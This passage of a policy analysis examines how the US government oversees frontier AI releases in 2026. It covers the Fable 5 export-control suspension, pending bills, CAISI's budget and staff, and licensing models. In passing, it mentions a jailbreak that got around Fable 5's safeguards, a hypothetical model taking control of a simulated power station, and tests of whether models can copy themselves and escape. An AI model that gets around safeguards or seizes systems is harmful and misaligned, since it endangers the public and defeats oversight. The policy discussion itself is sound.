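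A developer also needs a body to appeal to, and it must see the reasons for a decision to argue against them properly. Finally, a power that covers only release still lets the developer use a blocked model internally, even to build the next one.

Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, officials have to stop it before release or not at all.

### A voluntary order and an unpublished framework

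The White House first chose a voluntary arrangement. In late May, it invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order but then postponed it, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June and gave agencies 60 days to carry out its main section on frontier models.

The White House's text of the order requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

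Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners have exclusive access. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials find a danger during the 30 days. It contains no test for biological weapons, no appeal process and no rule on internal use.

The executive order states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. Officials therefore cannot use the section to impose either requirement, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. A law firm's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), adds that the order has no penalty for developers that do not take part, though they may find it harder to win government contracts or become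 trusted partners.

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But Semafor reported, just before officials briefed companies on 4 August, that those three and Meta had yet to see the details. Both reports can be right if the companies saw an earlier draft but not the finished framework. That would fit Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes ten weeks of close work with the government on the approach behind the June order. The leading developers probably helped to shape the framework but, like everyone else, had to wait to learn what the final version contained.

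The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Constantin says the framework is unclassified, but CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not published it by 10 September. Semafor pointed out that a company that missed the briefing might have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read the framework.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them before the launch.

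Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

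Anthropic and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks described a flaw that could make a cyber weapon work, and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities.

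Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic said every model it tested could do the same, including its older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could check it. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable took very little capability away from attackers.

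On 12 June, an official could still have worried that one gap in the safeguards would lead to others, since the model was exceptionally good at hacking. That was a reason to investigate urgently, and perhaps to suspend access for a few days, but not to leave Anthropic guessing at the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models. These accounts are compatible, because the letter named a general risk that export law covers but didn't explain what the models could do for a foreign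 spy.

The restriction's legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips going to China. Rozenshtein thought the authority plausible, but this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

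Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why access to the model is hard to classify as an export. The law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but somebody who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model by distillation. But the rules exempt compiled software from this form of export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. The letter also applied to every foreign national, although the rule it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries.

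Congress seems to have seen the gap as well. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it. On 18 June, a letter to Lutnick published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called his action "a significant new application of export control authorities". The company Legion Legaltech sued the government five days later. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

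On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the suspension was hampering defensive work, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

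The emergency measure against two models also gave officials influence over models that Anthropic had not yet finished. Besides the filter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on how it would release future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Commerce could impose the licence again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

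Anthropic gained some influence as well. It offered the government staff, computing power and tests that officials could use across the industry. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The criteria are how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

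These criteria are sensible, and officials had no agreed scale of their own in June. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first two. But if the government adopts the scale, companies that it may one day order to withdraw a model will have written much of the standard for such orders. A regulator could keep the four criteria but set its own threshold for acting.

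### Was the government regularly blocking releases?

ARI claims that the administration regularly blocks frontier releases using criteria it hasn't specified. In the second well-documented case, also from June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release.

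OpenAI launched the model on 26 June to around 20 partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each customer, which OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI itself described the limited launch as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), and wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also said it didn't want this process to become the long-term default. According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the White House cleared a wider launch after technical tests and talks with the company, and OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July.

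OpenAI received the request within two weeks after its main competitor lost both of its newest models overnight. The restriction may have been legally voluntary, but OpenAI's executives would have been reckless to ignore what could happen if they refused.

The evidence supports the part of ARI's claim about criteria. The government gave Anthropic no technical standard to meet, and later classified the thresholds in its framework. ARI's phrase "preventing releases" is less accurate, since officials withdrew Fable after its release and narrowed the launch of GPT-5.6 for 13 days. Two cases in one month are also too few to show that officials regularly intervene. Hashim and colleagues gave ARI's view some support in December by describing approval before release as the administration's current approach. But private requests leave little public trace, so outsiders can't tell whether there were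 more cases. A published count of requests, even without the companies' names, would let them check.

### What other powers would allow

OpenAI's blueprint would replace such requests with its compulsory federal evaluation, which could not block a model, or delay its release if the evaluation ran late. Officials would at least learn about a danger, and a developer that ignored a written warning would find it hard to defend itself in court if somebody was later hurt.

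The American AI Security Act, a bipartisan House bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the evaluation more force. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to let the NSA examine a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace the NSA because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

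Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department. As introduced in 2025, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part. An objection in the Senate stopped the bill on 29 September 2026.

Another group of senators has been negotiating a broader draft, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would place AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. It would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty of care usually matters in court after somebody has been harmed, so the power to block would be the draft's main means of stopping an unsafe model before its release.

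The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would forbid the release of an advanced model without approval. The SAFE draft would instead let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and it covers internal deployment as well as release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Secretary could issue emergency halts almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. Until then, the Secretary would lack much of the testing system meant to show which models should be stopped.

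Anthropic's October draft would make intervention much harder. As Baker Botts explains, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Its high threshold for harm would further limit when Commerce could intervene. An outside evaluator who found one of the listed kinds of imminent danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours.

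The government's treatment of Anthropic over the past year explains much of this design. The Commerce Department had suspended the company's models without going to a judge, and the Pentagon had tried to label it a "supply chain risk", which Rozenshtein considered legally dubious. Requiring officials to go to a judge is a reasonable protection against such treatment, but the draft also sets a demanding threshold, and the two together could leave officials unable to stop a model whose danger is serious but uncertain.

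ARI proposes a 72-hour emergency order. An order this short needs less evidence than a permanent ban because a mistake costs less. If withdrawing a model cost $10 million a day, a mistaken 72-hour order would cost $30 million, compared with $180 million for the 18-day Fable suspension. But three days is very little time to test a frontier model, so officials would also need the power to issue a longer order afterward.

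Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine for a large developer is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for giving misleading answers. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can hold a structured dialogue with the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine.

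For Developer A, with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is only about 11 days' revenue. A company that expected to lose more than that by delaying a model might prefer to pay the fine, although it would also have to consider its reputation and the risk of further action. The Act generally exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if they aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

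### One model, two dates

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and gives any required evaluator access that day. On 20 March, a tester reports that the model took control of a simulated power station in 2 of 50 attempts. An error in the simulation may have helped it, and checking this will take about three weeks. The developer wants to release the model anyway. Assume for comparison that each proposal is already in force.

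| Regime | 1 April | 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 voluntary framework | Access period over; developer may begin with trusted partners | Public release allowed |
| Export control letter on 20 March, lasting 18 days | Blocked in practice | Allowed |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Allowed if the evaluation is finished or late | Allowed on the same terms |
| Gottheimer-Lawler bill, with extension | Blocked while the review continues | Allowed if the developer follows the NSA's recommendations or the NSA is late |
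| MONITOR Act | Blocked unless approved | Blocked unless approved |
| SAFE draft | Blocked if the Commerce Secretary decides so | Blocked if the Commerce Secretary decides so |
| Anthropic's October draft | Allowed unless a judge has halted it | Allowed unless a judge has halted it |
| ARI's emergency order, issued on 20 March | Order expired on 23 March | Officials need another power |
| EU AI Act | Allowed unless the Commission has intervened | Allowed unless the Commission has intervened |

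The Senate duty-of-care draft would also let the federal government block the model on either date. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the developer could release the model on either date if it had taken part in the testing programme.

The tester should know by about 10 April whether the danger is real, so officials need a power that lasts until then if they are to decide on good evidence. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill gives them enough time only because of its extension. Its first 30 days end on 31 March, 11 days after the report, but the second 30 run until 30 April. If the NSA had not finished by then, the developer could release the model on 1 May even if the tester had confirmed the danger. Congress could fix this by allowing release at the deadline only if nobody has reported a serious problem.

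The same bill could also discourage thorough repairs. If the developer retrains the model on 25 March to remove the danger, and the change counts as a substantial modification, a new review might begin. That review could last until 24 April, or 24 May with an extension. A developer might choose a small patch instead to avoid the wait. A shorter review for changes that only reduce risk would help, provided someone checked that the changes didn't add new risks.

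Anthropic's draft does not deal well with this uncertainty. Under its 72-hour duty, Commerce would receive the report by 23 March, but only if a registered evaluator judged the risk imminent. Two successes in 50 attempts, with a possible error in the test, might not persuade a cautious evaluator of that, let alone a judge. The developer could then release the model on 1 April, more than a week before anyone knew whether the power station result was real.

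The European Commission is unlikely to complete an evaluation and a dialogue with the company within 12 days. It would probably act after the release, which might still be in time if the developer ran the model on its own servers. If the developer had published the weights on 1 April, a recall in May would achieve almost nothing.

These regimes look even weaker on internal use. Most would let the developer use the model to write code or train its successor throughout March and April, although the tester's finding is just as relevant to those uses. The SAFE draft is the clearest exception because it requires testing before internal deployment. Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also prevent the developer from using the model to improve later ones before 30 April.

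### How much secrecy the work needs

Some secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its cyber tests, developers could train models to pass them, and hostile governments could learn which weaknesses worry American officials most. Publicly describing a working jailbreak would also help others use it before the developer had fixed it.

None of this explains why the rest of the framework is secret. Without revealing a test question, the government could publish who makes the decision, how long they may take, what evidence the company will see and how the company can appeal. It could show classified evidence to company staff with security clearances. The June order already discloses some of the procedure, and nobody has suggested that this made the country less safe.

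Secrecy also makes it harder to tell a security decision from a political one. After the Fable letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. Lutnick may have acted only on the evidence he had, but neither Anthropic nor the public could check this without a published standard that applied to every developer. Without such a standard, a rival might also conclude that good relations with the White House matter more than good safeguards.

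The best argument for giving officials discretion is that it lets them act quickly. The Commerce Department's letter took effect the same evening, which could matter enormously if attackers were already using a jailbreak against hospitals. A new kind of danger may also fall outside any list Congress writes in advance. But a law can allow a halt on the same day and still require officials to justify it soon afterwards. In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

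If the government had needed a judge's approval to keep Fable offline for longer than 72 hours, it could still have suspended the model on Friday evening, 12 June. By Monday evening it would have had to show the judge what the jailbreak could do, in private if necessary, and Anthropic could have replied that weaker models did the same. The judge might have extended the suspension for a week to let CAISI test that claim. Officials would have lost little protection, and everyone else would have known much sooner that someone independent had examined the evidence.

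## Staffing and funding a public body that can judge for itself

A judge who gave CAISI a week to test Anthropic's claim about weaker models would need CAISI to have staff free that week. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Meta reported spending more than twice that amount on federal lobbying in 2024.

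### What independent judgement requires

To dispute a developer's test result, an official has to be able to tell whether it reflects the model's ability or a flaw in the test. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work, points out that evaluators must comb through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning. A model may have failed because a question was flawed, or passed by trying every possible answer. Few people can do this work well, and developers also want to hire them.

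IFP's estimates assume a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised $555,000 a year plus shares for a head of preparedness to run its work on severe risks. That is a senior post, so the gap for an ordinary engineer is probably smaller. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, can use special authorities to pay senior researchers above the normal cap, but not as much as OpenAI offered.

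Tests for weapons knowledge may also draw on classified information. Evaluators then need security clearances, which generally go only to US citizens, excluding many AI researchers. They also need computers approved for classified work and a way to run the model on them. In her review of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan calls this a considerable procurement and security task. She adds that CAISI lacks usable channels for receiving classified material from agencies outside the Commerce Department.

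Access to models is uneven even inside the government. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and hospitals, still could not use an earlier Mythos model weeks after Anthropic released it.

A public body with enough staff and money can still be ignored. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced it offline in June, and that CAISI's head was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. The evaluations appear to have had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and several business leaders fought over. More staff would not have changed that. A law could at least require whoever orders or lifts a halt to record what CAISI found and explain any departure from it.

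### What the public bodies have now

CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which brought its 2026 budget to about $15 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions and $56 million for all of the institute's AI work in 2026, of which CAISI is only a part. It requests 34 more positions and another $16 million. IFP says this would bring CAISI's budget to $27 million, but that officials drew up the request before models' hacking abilities jumped in the spring.

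Congress has not agreed to it. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws usually keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level. Since the loan covered only the two earlier years, CAISI could have less money in 2027 than in 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute is better funded and staffed. In 2025, it reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but its AI safety unit, which deals with the most capable models, is only one of several units.

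New York's oversight body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), can bill large developers for its costs. It will also have help from a new centre at Binghamton University, a public university. The Paypers reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review the safety frameworks that companies submit. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, a one-off sum more than five times CAISI's yearly appropriation. If the money were spread over ten years and none of it went on buildings or computers, it would pay for about 16 technical staff at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each a year, including overheads.

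The Paypers does not name the donors. A gift from a developer whose framework the centre will review would create a serious conflict of interest, while one from a retired alumnus might be harmless. Anyone relying on the centre's findings should know who gave the money and whether the donors can withhold later instalments or have a say in appointments.

### Twenty-five reviews or sixty

To see how far these budgets go, suppose five developers each release five major models a year, and a proper evaluation takes 12 people one month, or one person-year. The 25 evaluations would take 25 person-years. If each developer instead released a new variant every month, and every variant needed the full evaluation, the 60 evaluations would take 60 person-years. At an assumed $350,000 per person-year, the first workload would cost $8.75 million a year and the second $21 million.

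The table assumes that CAISI spends its entire budget on evaluators at that price.

| Yearly budget | Evaluators it could pay | Enough for 25 evaluations? | Enough for 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 28 | Just | No |
| $15 million (2026, with the loan) | 42 | Yes | No |
| $20 million (pending House bill, H.R. 9363) | 57 | Yes | No, 3 short |
| $27 million (2027 request) | 77 | Yes | Yes |
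| $84 million (IFP's "equipped" CAISI) | 240 | Yes | Yes |

This makes the smaller budgets look more adequate than they are, because tests have to be developed before anyone can run them. In IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI, developing evaluations and standards costs $24.6 million a year, while monitoring the field and running evaluations costs $13.7 million. The $13.7 million would pay for 39 people, enough for 25 evaluations but not for 60, and they would also have to cover Chinese models. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored H.R. 9363, told a hearing in July that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He had proposed that figure as an amendment to the bill, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

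A body staffed for the average month would also fall behind in busy ones. With 25 evaluators, it can field two full teams. If all five developers finish a model in the same month, which is quite likely when they are racing each other, the teams can complete only two evaluations in 30 days. OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer go ahead when its evaluation is late, so under a 30-day deadline the other three models could reach the public without a finished evaluation. A single 30-day extension, like the one in the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, would let the teams finish two more, leaving one unfinished. To finish all five on time, the body would need 60 evaluators, more than twice the number its yearly total suggests.

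Khan is therefore right that the blueprint's compulsory evaluation binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". By this arithmetic, it would bind least in the months with the most new models. She suggests either matching the funding to the workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The extension would cost less, but it only helps if the backlog is temporary, and at 60 evaluations a year, 25 people would fall further behind every month.

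The blueprint sensibly addresses part of this by making evaluation compulsory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, but it doesn't specify who decides when that is. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could gain from an underfunded CAISI, because compulsory evaluation would start late and CAISI would then miss deadlines.

If the 35 extra variants each needed only 3 people for a month, the total work would fall from 60 person-years to about 34. AI tools may also take over much of the reading. But someone has to decide which variants get the lighter review, and the developer knows best how much it changed each one. A regulator that accepted the developer's word would save money but lose some of its independence, so it should fully review a random sample of the variants the developer calls minor.

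### Where the money comes from

Tax funding makes the regulator financially independent of the companies it examines, but politicians can still cut its budget, whether or not lobbyists encourage them. Even an agency with urgent work, such as CISA, is exposed to this risk. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked to eliminate 867 of CISA's positions, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*. CISA had only 2,389 staff in January. Congress may well refuse, since MeriTalk reported in November that Senate appropriators had instead proposed about $77 million more than in 2026. Even so, specialists are hard to recruit to an agency whose staff might lose their jobs in the next budget.

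Fees on developers would be a steadier source of funding, and the companies could easily afford them. IFP's $84 million, split equally between five developers, comes to $16.8 million each. A flat fee would burden the smallest developers most, so a levy proportional to revenue or research spending would be fairer.

Since 1992, drug companies have helped pay for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, and their fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and the typical review time fell from about two years to about one over the following decade. Patients got useful drugs sooner, a benefit that critics of fee funding sometimes overlook.

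In return for the companies' fees, the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews, which it negotiates with the industry every five years before Congress renews the fees. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that the FDA approved many drugs shortly before their deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need severe new warnings. FDA staff disputed the findings, and the explanation may be that harder cases take longer to decide. But if the pattern is real, the deadlines did more harm than the fees themselves. A drug still does not go on sale because the FDA misses a deadline, and OpenAI's blueprint and the Gottheimer-Lawler bill would both put more pressure on reviewers than the FDA's deadlines do.

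Congress could charge companies a levy without bargaining with them by fixing it in law, collecting it every year whatever the regulator finds, and giving the companies no part in setting the regulator's targets. It should also keep some tax funding, because if five companies supply the whole budget and one of them fails or moves abroad, the regulator could lose a fifth of its income at once.

IFP also favours a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and joint projects. IFP would leave Congress to fund CAISI's core work, which is the right division. A developer does little harm by paying for a fellowship that trains evaluators, provided it doesn't choose the fellows, but paying for the test its next model has to pass would put it in a much better position to influence the result.

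### People who have worked for the companies

Khan thinks it is close to unavoidable that people will move between companies and the public evaluator, because so much of the expertise is inside developers. OpenAI's blueprint would make such moves easier, with temporary "tours of duty" for AI researchers and faster hiring rules like those the government used for its CHIPS semiconductor programme. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also wants tours of duty. Khan objects that the blueprint proposes no safeguards against conflicts of interest, and that faster hiring won't close the pay gap.

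A secondee who works for the government while keeping a job at an AI developer brings knowledge that is only weeks old. However, she may also be judging a colleague's work, or reading a rival's secrets shortly before returning to the developer. Someone who has resigned from a developer to join the government has fewer ties to it, but may still own shares whose value depends on its next release. Staff on loan from other agencies or universities are less likely to have such conflicts, and usually know less about the newest models.

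The obvious safeguard is recusal, which means people don't examine a company they recently worked for or hold shares in. In a small body, recusal can exclude the person it needs. If 8 of 25 evaluators came from Developer A, 17 could still examine A's models, enough for a full team. But if CAISI had only two specialists in engineered viruses and both came from A, no qualified person could check A's results on the most dangerous subject. So a regulator should recruit from several companies and keep at least one expert in each risk domain who has never worked for any of them.

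Where officials work after they leave also matters. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient with other firms that might have hired them. A ban on joining one particular company would not prevent that wider leniency, but a paid cooling-off period would. At a salary of $195,200, a year's pay for each departing evaluator is a low price for this protection, although too long a ban would put off the people a regulator most needs.

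### The government's own interests

A public body that is independent of every developer can still face pressure from its own government, which buys AI models, uses them for national security and promotes the industry.

The government has useful power as a customer because it can refuse to buy a model that fails a test. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation. But a buyer cares mostly about reliability and price, and a reliable, affordable model can still help a stranger build a weapon. Once an agency depends on a model to process benefit claims, its managers also have a reason to hope that nobody finds a fault serious enough to withdraw it.

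CAISI's duties give it a promoter's conflict of interest. When the Commerce Department turned the former AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Its duties, as NIST lists them, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The staff who find a dangerous flaw in an American model therefore work for an organisation that also has to persuade Europeans not to regulate that model too heavily. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the two roles in 1974, after years of criticism that the commission put promotion first.

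In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The letter does not establish that the reports were true. If they were, the government itself silenced the evaluator, so no developer would have needed to. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. If it published only those, outsiders would struggle to tell its science from trade policy.

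The government may want to use a model's dangerous abilities for its own security work. If an NSA evaluator finds that a model can break into widely used software, that ability threatens American companies but could also help the agency spy on foreign ones. The agency may prefer to keep the software's flaw secret while exploiting it. This is a good reason to have a civilian body see the NSA's results and to give Congress a classified copy.

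Supporters of CAISI disagree about how to protect it. H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously, would write it into law so that a later commerce secretary could not abolish it alone. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends more money for CAISI and protection for its mission against political turnover, so the idea appeals to Trump's allies as well as his opponents. OpenAI would have CAISI's director report directly to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. This would help the director be heard, but it would also bring the evaluators closer to the politics that seem to have overridden them in June. A legal duty to publish findings, with classified parts removed, would protect them more than a higher place in the hierarchy.

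### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other members, none of them from CAISI: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management and the Pentagon's research chief.

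The group's main job is to keep the United States ahead. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". It also reports that he has no background in the technology industry and that the head of Nvidia still advises the president on AI. Trump promised to "cherish" the industry, "help it, and watch over it" in a September post about his plans for an AI czar, quoted in The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. An official can do all three when a model is merely useful, but has to choose among them when a test result is bad and a Chinese rival is close behind.

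Clayton has some relevant experience from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices companies' disclosures to investors. The commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions under him, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. He will know how a regulator gets information from reluctant firms. But the Force has not announced any evaluators of its own, so it will need to rely on CAISI, the NSA or the companies to judge the models.

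It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, so the report is due about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The report could recommend a budget for CAISI. Some help might not have to wait for Congress, because the Office of Personnel Management oversees federal hiring and can approve exceptions to some of the rules that slow it down.

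## Choosing between licensing and other schemes

Even a well-staffed evaluator needs a law that determines what happens when it has doubts about a model. Under licensing, nobody may carry out an activity until a public body has approved it, so unresolved doubts keep the model off the market. Under most other schemes, a developer may go ahead unless somebody stops it, or may go ahead and be held liable for any damage later.

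### What a licence can cover

A government can license a company, a training run or a release. A company licence works like a banking licence: the applicant shows that it has competent managers, good security and enough money, and can then build models without seeking approval for each one. A licence for a training run is closer to the special certificate needed to fly an experimental aircraft in the United States, because a test flight can kill people long before anyone sells the aircraft. A release licence resembles the approval of a medicine.

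Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing only the release of models might be inadequate if models could do large-scale harm, because even before a release, developers use the model internally and thieves can steal it. They suggested that a licence to train models could require good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each training run.

Suppose a developer needs a licence at every stage. In January, inspectors approve its security and management. In March, it applies to train a new model and describes the tests it will run during training. In August, it submits the results and applies to release the model. The regulator knows least in March, because the model doesn't exist yet. It knows most in August, but by then the developer has already spent its money and will fight hardest against a refusal.

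A licence usually comes with conditions, such as reporting incidents and admitting inspectors. Anderljung and colleagues propose matching the conditions to the assessed risk. If tests found no severe danger but left real uncertainty, the developer could release the model under close monitoring, and officials might relax the restrictions after about 12 months if no problems had emerged. If a model had both safe and very dangerous uses, the developer might have to check its customers' identities and limit fine-tuning. If no safeguard could reliably control a severe danger, the developer would withhold the model and consider deleting it.

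A licence can also expire. People often find ways to make an old model more capable, and a developer that has to renew its licence must test the model again, without officials first having to prove that anything has changed.

The regulator can revoke a licence if the developer breaks its conditions or new dangers appear. Revoking a release licence stops one model, but revoking a company licence could shut down a business that thousands of hospitals, banks and public offices rely on, so officials would rarely dare to do it. They also need smaller penalties, such as fining the company or barring a director, as American securities regulators can.

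### Proposals since 2023

When Sam Altman testified to the Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, he proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, favoured rules for particular uses of AI over a new agency.

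That September Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's leaders, published a framework for a licensing law. An independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. Applicants would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit them, and its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. Congress never enacted the framework, and the senators' later bill would require developers to take part in federal testing but not to get approval.

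Anderljung and colleagues, writing between the hearing and the framework, were more cautious about licensing than either. They would reserve it for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and thought applying it to the models of 2023 might be excessive. They also wanted governments to invest in standards and expert staff before relying on strict enforcement. They cited two American polls in which the public was less hesitant, with 52% and 70% of respondents supporting advance approval of certain AI systems by a regulator.

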